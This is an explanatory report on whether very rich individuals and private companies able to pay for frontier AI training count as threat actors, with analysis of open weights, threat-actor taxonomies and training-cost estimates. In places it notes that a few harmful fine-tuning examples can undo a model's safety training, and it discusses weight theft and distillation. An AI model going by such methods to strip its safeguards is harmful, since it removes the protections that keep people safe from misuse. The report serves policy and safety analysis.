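# Billionaires and private companies as actors able to fund frontier AI training

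## Why training cost matters to the case for restricting model weights

Training the most capable AI models costs so much that few people or organisations can do it. People who worry about the misuse of AI often count this expense as a protection, because a criminal group that cannot build such a model can only misuse one that somebody else built, and the builder can refuse to share it. But some very rich individuals and private companies may be able to pay for a model of their own. Elon Musk's company xAI is the standard example. Whether such people and firms belong among the possible sources of serious harm from AI, and whether their existence weakens the case for keeping models from the public, depends on what their money buys.

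### What training produces

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting such models from theft applied the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is probably no longer there, but it can still do everything it could do then, including harmful things.

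These models are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are numbers that represent the strength of each connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, they feed it to the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. They then adjust the weights further in post-training, to make the model useful for particular tasks and to train it to refuse harmful requests.

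Training produces a file of model weights. The file is large (RAND estimated terabytes), but anyone who obtains it can copy it and run or alter the model.

Compute is the computing work used to develop an AI model. Specialists often count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The final training run produces the released model. Developers first run experiments, abandon some attempts and often generate artificial training data, and R&D compute covers all of this work. The cost of the final run alone therefore understates what a newcomer would have to spend. Bengio and colleagues put the combined cost of data, specialised labour and compute for a leading system built from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

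### Open weights and hosted access

A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a website or, from their own software, through an API (application programming interface). Customers receive answers but not the weights. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that this term overstates what most developers share, since they usually keep back the training data or the full code. An outsider with the weights can use and modify the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

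Some arrangements fall between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights outright. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Even after a staged release, publishing the weights sharply reduces the developer's control. A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, cut off abusers, repair a faulty safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over downloaded copies. The developer can't reverse this later, because nobody can recall the copies.

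Safeguards inside the weights do not make up for the loss. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on new examples, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. The attacker can ask the model to write these examples. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Hosting is also an imperfect barrier, because some companies offer fine-tuning through their APIs and customers can use it to override safeguards, but the host can at least close a customer's account.

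None of this makes publishing weights a mistake in general. Open weights let independent researchers study a model's internals, hospitals or banks keep sensitive data on their own premises, and small firms compete with large ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. The dispute is mostly about the few models at or near the frontier.

### Where cost enters the dispute

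According to RAND, the weights are the end product of everything difficult about building an advanced model, including the compute, the data and the improvements in method. An attacker would need all of these to reproduce the weights, but to use a copy would need only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its general design, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND's 2024 figures are dated but show the gap. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a model of that period cost less than half a cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that open weights can therefore give advanced capabilities to malicious actors who lack the resources and knowledge to build a model themselves.

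This is the cost barrier, and a little notation helps to show whom it stops. Let T be the cost of training a model equal to the one in question, R the cost of running a copy (and of altering it, if need be), and B the sum that some person or group can spend. Withholding the weights decides whether they get such a model only when

R ≤ B < T.

Suppose, hypothetically, that training a model costs $500 million and running it from published weights costs $1 million. A group with $5 million could use the published weights but could not afford to train the model, so withholding the weights shuts it out. A person with $5 billion to spend could train an equal model even if other developers withheld their weights. Withholding weights therefore protects much less against people who can train an equal model themselves than against those who cannot.

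Restricting model weights may still hinder a buyer rich enough to train a model. Training one instead of downloading it takes money and time, and the buyer has to hire people and order equipment, which others may notice. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes marginal risk as the degree to which a model raises risk beyond what is already within reach. By that definition, publishing the weights could give a group with $5 million a whole capability it would otherwise lack, while it would save a billionaire the expense and delay of training.

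The inequality also simplifies the real situation. R is not small for the largest models, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier open weights to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, but they add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. T changes over time, since better chips and methods lower the price of reaching any given level of performance while the frontier keeps advancing. Some people may also avoid paying T by stealing the weights or by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and costs far less than training from scratch.

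In July 2026 the argument over open weights became a public quarrel among American technology companies. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta and others also signed, opposed restrictions. One benefit it named was that startups and universities can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". Supporters of restrictions worry that other users can do the same. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

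Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and wanted compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei's chief fear was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models for themselves, and Amodei wrote that whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. The same reasoning applies to any private person who can train a frontier model and use it without releasing it.

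A comment by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the following month, explains how cost came to matter so much. Alexander had objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to share its work openly because he assumed that advanced AI would depend on clever algorithms, and that anyone who obtained the algorithm could continue the research as a frontier laboratory. Open sharing became less alarming once it was clear that progress depends on enormous amounts of compute, since people who download a model can use it but not improve it. This slightly overstates the limit, because they can fine-tune the model, though they can't train its successor. A buyer who can afford frontier training could train the successor too, and would not have to remove anyone else's safeguards.

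### The claim in five steps

Analysts of misuse speak of threat actors, meaning people or groups that might cause serious harm, and describe them by capability and intent. The claim that rich individuals and private companies belong among them, and that cost does not hold them back, comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some individuals and companies can pay for frontier training.
2. Paying is enough to get them a frontier model.
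3. Some of them may intend harm, or accept great risks to other people.
4. Nobody reliably checks them.
5. Therefore, for this group, the line between safe and dangerous developers depends on intent and oversight, not on cost.

Comparing fortunes with training costs is not enough to establish Premise 1, because most large fortunes consist of shares, and an owner who sells many of them may push down their price or lose control of the company. The premise would be weaker if the full cost, including R&D compute, chips and salaries, were more than anyone could raise without giving lenders or investors a say in the project. That is a real possibility for individuals. A company spends its investors' money, so the premise could hold for companies even if it fails for people acting alone. The premise also depends on how capable a model must be to pose the danger. If the danger begins at a fixed level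 of capability, falling prices will put such a model within more people's reach every year. If it comes only from having the best model in the world, the buyer must keep up with rivals who are also spending more each year.

An input that money cannot buy, or cannot buy in time, would count against premise 2. Chips may be scarce, a power connection may take years, experienced researchers may refuse to work for a particular owner, and some of the know-how may exist only inside the leading companies. A very well-funded project that never caught up would be good evidence of such an obstacle, and so would a supplier that refused to sell to a buyer at any price. A single successful project would show only that one buyer succeeded, perhaps with the help of a reputation or an existing business that another buyer with the same money would lack.

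Premise 3 is the awkward one because some members of almost any group *may* intend harm. Read that loosely, the premise can't be refuted and supports very little. Being able to fund a model isn't evidence of wanting to misuse it. A stronger version would have to identify a motive for which a frontier model is a sensible tool, and it would be weaker if people with that motive could get what they want more cheaply, for instance by renting access to someone else's model. The half about risk is easier to test because companies leave a record. It would be much weaker if the firms that critics call reckless turned out to test and guard their models about as well as their competitors do.

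Evidence against premise 4 would be cases in which someone blocked a decision that a company's controlling owner wanted, and the refusal held. The controlling owner is whoever can decide what the company does, whatever share of it they hold. Directors, investors, staff or a safety team might block a decision from inside the company, and a government, a court or a supplier might do so from outside. A right to receive reports is weaker evidence than a power to stop a training run, and a power that nobody has used is hard to judge. Premise 4 has some importance even if premise 3 is false. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", while granting that many leaders of frontier laboratories are thoughtful people.

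The conclusion can fail even if all four premises are true, because the premises may be true of different people. If everyone who can pay for training is closely watched, then the "some" who can pay and the "some" whom nobody watches are different groups, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

The contrast between cost and oversight implied by "not on cost" may be partly false, because high cost could itself lead to oversight. Spending on this scale involves chip makers, landlords, power companies, banks and hundreds of employees, any of whom might ask questions or refuse to take part. How much oversight this creates depends on whether they can see what they are contributing to and whether they would give up the business.

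Step 5 applies only to those who can train a frontier model themselves. Training cost is still a barrier for everyone else, so the existence of rich private developers does not make restricting weights futile, though some people conclude that it does.

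## How threat actors are classified, and where rich individuals and companies fall

Security specialists use "threat actor" in more than one sense. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers anyone who instigates a risk and has "the capability to do harm". The definition in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, covers only people and organisations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". A ransomware gang meets both definitions, but someone who builds a dangerous model for honest reasons may meet only the first.

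### Threats, hazards, negligence and competition

Capability is the means to do something, such as money, staff, equipment or skill. Intent here means the aim of doing harm. According to a note in the *Threat* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, analysts use both to estimate how likely a deliberate attacker is to attempt an attack. For other dangers, they estimate only how likely the harmful event is to happen. A company with enormous means and no wish to hurt anyone would rate low as a deliberate attacker but might still rate high as a source of unintended harm.

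A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it to. US officials sometimes call hazards threats too. The Department of Homeland Security's definition of "threat", which FEMA's *Definitions* repeats, includes natural events, so an earthquake is a threat even though no actor is behind it. A careless AI company is closer to what the department calls an "accidental hazard", which *Appendix E Glossary*, a list of the department's terms, defines as a source of harm "created by negligence, error, or unintended failure". A negligent operator is a person or company that runs something dangerous without due care.

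A competitor wants customers, researchers or a technical lead, and the losses it causes fall on other firms. It becomes a threat actor if it starts stealing from them. A company that competes with its rivals can also be a negligent operator to everyone else. If its owner decides to use the model against somebody, the company becomes a threat actor, even if it buys no more chips. The distinctions matter because inspections or fines may be enough to change a negligent operator's behaviour, whereas someone who intends harm has a reason to hide the project from inspectors.

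### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy is the most detailed classification of actors who might misuse AI. It is meant to make developers specify whose misuse they are simulating before they test a model. Zhang describes an actor by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. Technical sophistication runs from typing prompts to altering weights and inventing new methods. Prior domain knowledge is what the actor already knows about fields such as microbiology or hacking. Organisational capacity runs from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred people or more. Operational infrastructure is the equipment an actor already has, and financial capacity is what the actor could still buy. Time horizon is how long the actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation.

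The five financial tiers are:

- less than $1,000
- $1,000 to $50,000
- $50,000 to $1 million
- $1 million to $10 million
- more than $10 million

Zhang set these boundaries mainly by looking at what terrorists and criminals have spent. Nearly all of the plots in a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars and fall in the third tier. The top tier includes Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin, which cost about $69 million, as well as building a maximum-containment biological laboratory and pre-training a frontier model. Zhang associates this tier with states and "near-state" actors, and calls it preliminary because so few operations on that scale have left financial records.

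For rich individuals and companies, the top tier is too wide to be of much use. It groups someone with $10 million with someone who has ten thousand times as much, $100 billion. Zhang divides the range from $1,000 to $10 million, which spans the same ratio, into three tiers. Since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch, the top tier includes both people who can afford to train one and people who can't. The "near-state" label can also mislead, since the tier includes Aum Shinrikyo, a private religious movement. Aum is the tier's only example that combines private money with a proven intention to kill, and it spent the money on chemistry.

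Zhang's taxonomy deliberately omits intent because it classifies the capacities that would help an adversary do harm. Its two worked examples are a radicalised graduate researcher working alone in a university laboratory and a group of five criminals who want money. Zhang mentions their motives in the text, but the six-part code for each actor does not record them. A graduate researcher with the same training, savings and laboratory access but no wish to hurt anyone would get the same code except for time horizon, which presupposes a harmful objective. Omitting intent is reasonable in a tool for designing tests, where the tester has already assumed a hostile user, but it means that a high score does not establish that somebody is dangerous.

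### Whom the developers' policies describe

Zhang also collected every description of a possible misuser from the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by April 21, 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon's policy refers to a "non-subject matter expert" in the weapons category. OpenAI's mentions novices, experts, terrorists and professional hackers. Google DeepMind's describes actors with low to medium resources for weapons and well-resourced states for cyberattacks. Magic, a smaller developer, gives the most specific description, of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute to break critical infrastructure. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any misusers. Zhang criticizes many of the policies for using words like "expert" and "well-resourced"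 without explaining them.

None of these descriptions mentions very rich individuals or rival AI companies. Some are broad enough to include them, such as Meta's "group with extensive resources", but that phrase appears in a discussion of groups that want to misuse Meta's model, not groups that train their own.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses models that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that how well a developer must protect such a model depends on the strongest plausible threat actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", meaning one that enforces Anthropic's safety recommendations across the industry. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic adds that actors under such a regime need not count as threats to each other's weights.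 This implies that a developer outside the regime might count as a threat.

This is the only description in the survey that sorts actors by who supervises them, and a billionaire's secret laboratory would fit it well. But Anthropic uses it to decide how strongly to guard its own models, and a laboratory that trains and uses only its own model poses no threat to Anthropic's. Anthropic is also thinking of budgets much smaller than a frontier one. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs.

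### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers by the size of the operation they could mount. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints its definitions.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
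| 2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, and insiders |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

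These levels come from a RAND study of the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, which left out the misuse of a model through legitimate access. The $1 billion at level 5 is the spending on one operation by an organisation that already has state-level infrastructure, built up over decades. The figure does not measure the organisation's wealth or show who could afford to train a model.

RAND ranked money, staff, skill and existing access on a single scale, on which each level includes all the capacities of the levels below. It acknowledged that this was a simplification and advised readers to choose the level closest to the operation they fear. A billionaire who attempts theft doesn't fit any level well. Such a person could match the budget of level 5, but levels 4 and 5 also assume state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications, that a private person can't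 ordinarily buy.

Rich private developers might also be customers for stolen training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it, and that a thief without these might sell it to someone better equipped. A well-funded laboratory that lacks some know-how would be an obvious buyer, though such a laboratory may never have bought anything stolen.

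### Three invented cases

Suppose a billionaire finances a laboratory through shell companies, hires 150 engineers under secrecy agreements and trains a frontier model in a privately owned data centre. Outsiders do not know the laboratory exists, and even the engineers do not know what the model is for.

Suppose an ordinary company sells access to a frontier model. It obeys the law but does little safety testing because testing delays releases.

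The last hypothetical case is a publicly traded company that tests its models carefully. Its founder owns a small part of it but holds special shares that carry most of the votes, and can replace any director who objects to a decision.

Zhang's taxonomy hardly separates the three actors, though most people would worry about them for quite different reasons. All three employ people who can train a model and alter its weights, have more than a hundred staff, run frontier-scale computing and can spend far more than $10 million. They are likely to differ much only in prior domain knowledge, which depends on whether each has hired virologists or hackers.

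Time horizon is the first measure that is hard to apply to these actors. Zhang defines it as the time an actor spends pursuing a harmful objective. The careless company has no such objective, so strictly speaking it has no score. The billionaire is also hard to score. If the owner started the laboratory as a hobby and formed a harmful plan only after the model was finished, the time horizon would be perhaps a week, even though the lawful preparation took years.

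The listed company scores high on organisational capacity for the wrong reason. In Zhang's scheme, a central command helps lift a group into the upper tiers because it lets the group sustain a campaign and recover from failure. That makes sense for a terrorist organisation, whose members share its purpose. In a company, the important question may be whether the staff would carry out an order they thought was wrong, but under the scheme 150 people get the same score whether they would refuse or obey. The scheme also counts the billionaire's engineers as part of the threat, although they may know nothing of any plan.

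Operational infrastructure is a slightly better measure of outside control, though only a partial one. Zhang distinguishes equipment that an actor owns from equipment that someone else owns and can withdraw, so a billionaire who owns a data centre scores higher than one who rents from a cloud company. But the data centre's owner still depends on a power company and on the supplier of the next generation of chips.

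RAND's levels fit these cases even less well, since nobody in them is stealing anything. The careless company would normally appear in a RAND analysis as the victim. The founder of the listed company is hard to classify as an insider threat, which RAND places at level 3 and illustrates with a senior member of a research team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define the offence as acquiring or passing on know-how *without authorisation*, and a founder who decides what the company authorises can hardly commit it unless the company's rules bind the founder too.

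Two older schemes that Zhang reviews fill some of the gaps. STIX, a standard vocabulary for exchanging information about cyberattacks, includes "director" and "sponsor" among the roles a threat actor can play, which suits a billionaire who pays others to do the technical work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rates actors on their ability to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), which separates those who could build one from those who could only modify one. Neither addition would distinguish a careful listed company from a careless one, or show whether anybody could overrule the founder.

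### Whether the group is neglected

Some people call rich individuals and private companies a neglected class of threat actor, and lists of possible misusers do largely omit them. Zhang's survey, for example, includes no billionaires. This is partly because Zhang drew on records of terrorism and cybercrime, so the taxonomy reflects the kinds of people who carried out past attacks. Those records contain no case of a private owner training a frontier model to attack someone.

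A developer also has a sensible reason to leave the group out. Its policy covers the marginal risk of its own model, which is comparatively small for someone who can train an equally capable one. The omission is a problem only if readers treat these lists as a complete account of who might misuse AI, because a developer's list of outside misusers will not include the developer itself.

Writing on the concentration of power has long dealt with the owners and leaders of AI companies. Konwinski's essay is almost entirely about them, and the research organisation Forethought has examined how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Anthropic's recommendations for models that could automate top-level research also include controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round a company's internal usage rules. Zhang's survey would have missed such a clause because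 it covered only passages about weapons and cyberattacks.

So the group is familiar, but two sets of writers deal with it separately. Specialists in misuse grade the skill and budget of an outsider who wants to use a model, while writers on concentrated power ask what could restrain someone who already controls it. The second approach suits the three invented cases better, but it has no agreed scale comparable to Zhang's tiers, so owners are harder to compare.

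### Whether the label is fair to lawful companies

A company could reasonably object to being discussed as a threat actor. In everyday security work, the term means somebody to block, report or prosecute. Putting a law-abiding firm in the same category as Aum Shinrikyo implies guilt without evidence, and could harm the firm if a bank or chip supplier acted on it. The category would also be strangely large. If being able to train a frontier model is enough, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all threat actors, and so is any company that catches up with them.

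One can reply that the term need not imply malice. NIST's definition by capability does not mention motive. Despite its opening definition, the Open Risk Manual entry also describes VERIS, a scheme for classifying security incidents that allows an actor's role to be unintentional and even counts "Mother Nature" and random chance as external actors. Organisations also plan for misconduct by people they trust. A firm that requires two signatures on large payments is not accusing its finance director of theft, and Anthropic's clause about chief executives does not imply that its own has done anything wrong.

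This reply succeeds, but it makes the label much less informative, because "threat actor" then refers to capability alone and covers careful and careless companies equally. Many readers will also hear an accusation, however the writer defines the term. It is fairer to report capability and intent separately, for example by stating that a company can train a frontier model and that there is no evidence of harmful intent. A firm that neglects safety is more accurately called a "negligent operator", and it can answer that charge by showing how it tests and guards its models.

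## What frontier training costs and who could pay for it

The cost of training a frontier model can mean three different sums. The smallest is the price of the final training run. A developer also has to pay for the R&D compute used before that run, usually over a year or more. Some developers also build their own data centres, which costs roughly a hundred times as much as a single run. About 700 people might be able to pay for a run out of their own fortunes, but perhaps only one could pay for the data centres.

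### The final training run

xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading companies have disclosed little about their later models, and some of those runs were almost certainly larger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's run cost $490 million.

Epoch's estimate assumes 246 million chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran) on Nvidia's H100. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the total is $490 million. Epoch also calculated the cost as if xAI owned the chips, adding the value they lost during the run to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and again got $490 million. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million of this. Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't verify that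 number, which Epoch inferred from details of the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's often vague public statements.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) explain how they estimate the cost of a training run on chips that the developer owns. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones come out, and they counted only the value lost while the run was using the chips. At that rate, using $1 billion of new hardware for three months adds about $80 million to the cost of a run. They put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, about half the $78 million that RAND reported. Their estimates using cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average, which would explain most of the gap. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, twenty times as much as the run.

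If nobody knows the chip-hours, an analyst can work them out from the FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training actually achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu considered utilisation of 15% to 35% plausible for the main stage of training, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. Those ranges give costs from $12 million to $56 million, so an estimate can be off by a factor of two or more even when the FLOP count is exact.

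### A year of R&D compute

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
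| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns. Still, at all three companies most of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. A newcomer with only enough money for the final run would have to get everything right the first time, without any earlier tests.

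A newcomer might need fewer experiments than OpenAI did because it can learn from published research, rumours, or the behaviour of existing models, and can also train on those models' outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers save on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Z.ai's R&D compute for a year cost about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI's, but neither Chinese company was leading the field, so their spending shows what it costs to follow the leading developers.

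Compute is also only part of a developer's budget. Using press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. An owner who wanted a model for private use could avoid most of the cost of serving customers but would still need the staff. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four older models, including GPT-4, counting the shares they received as pay.

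Spending has risen a great deal since the year OpenAI spent $5 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure. If R&D still takes about 60% of Anthropic's compute, as it did in 2025, the company is spending on R&D compute at an annual rate of roughly $24 billion. That is a crude guess, but it suggests that $5 billion a year would no longer keep a laboratory at the frontier.

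### An owned campus

xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives a capital cost of $12.9 billion for the older site, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gave $35.8 billion for the newer one in August. Together they make $48.7 billion. The total is already out of date, because Colossus 2 has kept growing.

These costs are estimates from a model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of each gigawatt of IT power (the electricity that the computing equipment can draw) at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. Colossus 1 has 0.34 gigawatts, so it would cost about $12.9 billion. By November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.246 gigawatts, which implies about $47 billion for that site and $60 billion for both.

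Epoch often has to estimate a site's power, for example by counting cooling fans in satellite photographs. It expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. An error that large would put the $48.7 billion anywhere between $35 billion and $68 billion, though Colossus 2 is probably less uncertain because SpaceX gave chip numbers in its stock market filing. Another weakness is that Epoch applies the same price per gigawatt to every site, regardless of which chips the owner bought or what discount it negotiated. The result is the capital a site requires, which differs from the cash its owner has paid so far because the owner may repay loans over many years. SpaceX's audited spending on xAI is a separate figure.

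The $48.7 billion is far more than xAI needed to train Grok 4. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips and had cost $10.5 billion. Running continuously, that many chips would supply 246 million chip-hours in 51 days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware alone at $7 billion in March 2025, which fits Epoch's assumption that hardware is about two thirds of the capital cost.

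A data center campus can still earn rent after training ends. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A bank may also lend against a campus, but it would be much less likely to accept a failed training run as security.

### How large a fortune would be enough

Billionaires typically hold a large proportion of their wealth in company shares, according to *Billionaire Census 2026*, a report by the data company Altrata (Imberg and Shaban, 2026). Large shareholdings are hard to turn into cash. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner can safely sell a tenth of their fortune, though the real fraction varies from person to person.

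| What the owner pays for | Cost | Fortune needed | People above that line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final run like Grok 4's | $490 million | $4.9 billion | About 700 |
| A year of R&D compute like OpenAI's in 2024 | $5 billion | $50 billion | 29 |
| A campus like Colossus in August 2026 | $48.7 billion | $487 billion | 1 |

The first two counts come from Imberg and Shaban, whose data for 2025 show 703 people with more than $5 billion and 29 with more than $50 billion. Forbes probably counts more, since its 2026 list put the combined wealth of all billionaires at $20.1 trillion, while Altrata put it at $15.1 trillion. The Standard's *Elon Musk tops new Forbes billionaires list with worth of US839b* reports that Forbes ranked a $6.5 billion fortune 645th in the world. Only Musk could have paid for the campus, since he had $839 billion on that list and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, came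 second with $257 billion. This was still true on November 30, when Bloomberg's index put Musk's fortune at $891 billion, more than twice that of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon (International Business Times, *10 Richest Men In The World*, 2026).

Who could pay for the campus depends on how much of their wealth owners could raise. If they could raise a fifth, an owner would need a fortune of $244 billion, and Page would also qualify. If they could raise only a twentieth, an owner would need $974 billion. Musk had that much in early October, when Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, reported that his fortune exceeded $1 trillion. Eight weeks later he no longer did, because his estimated fortune had fallen by more than twice the cost of the campus. A plan to fund a laboratory by selling shares could therefore fail because of one bad quarter on the stock market.

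The table makes R&D look more affordable than it is, because the spending recurs every year. An owner who sold a tenth of the remaining fortune each year would have about 40% less after five years, unless the shares rose. The table also uses OpenAI's 2024 spending. An owner would need a fortune of $240 billion to cover the $24 billion a year guessed above for Anthropic by selling a tenth, and only Musk and Page had that much on the Forbes list.

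Following the leading laboratories costs much less than leading. A tenth of a $2.2 billion fortune would cover a year of R&D compute at Z.ai's level, and about 2,000 people have around that much wealth or more. Some individuals can therefore comfortably fund a single frontier training run or a laboratory that follows the leaders, but there may be only one or two who could fund a leading laboratory without outside funding.

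### Own money, investors' money and company cash

Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) set out possible futures for AI according to who pays for training in the RAND paper *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* They contrast people who want governments to pool resources for training with people who think the private sector can raise enough. A private developer can pay in several ways, and the calculation above covers only one, in which the owner spends a personal fortune.

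The owner may instead raise money by selling part of the laboratory to investors or by borrowing. Most of the independent laboratories have grown this way. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, more than the estimated cost of Colossus in August. Its founders didn't need to be among the world's richest people, and the company could spend more than twice as much as it earned in 2025. Counting billionaires is therefore a poor way to judge who can afford frontier training, because a founder whom investors trust may be able to spend more than almost any of them.

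However, investors usually expect a return, so this route suits someone with a product to sell. A laboratory that planned to keep its model secret would struggle to explain how it would repay them. Woodward and Rogoyski also consider the leading laboratories financially fragile because they depend on continued market confidence. Epoch's researchers are less worried for now. Their study of Anthropic's expansion in August concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier compute.

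The remaining method is to use the cash of a company one controls. A controlling owner can direct profits from an advertising or software business into AI without selling shares, even if they own only a small part of the company. Google and Meta pay for their AI laboratories largely from such businesses. But in June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the group as a whole would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

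### Renting and owning compute

Any developer, however funded, must also choose between renting and owning chips. Renting makes a frontier run possible for hundreds of millions of dollars, because a renter pays only for the 246 million chip-hours used, while an owner needs $10 billion before training starts. According to Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. MiniMax rented all of its R&D compute.

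There is a good deal of computing power to rent. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. But their share is growing, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. A newcomer would be bidding against companies that rent gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

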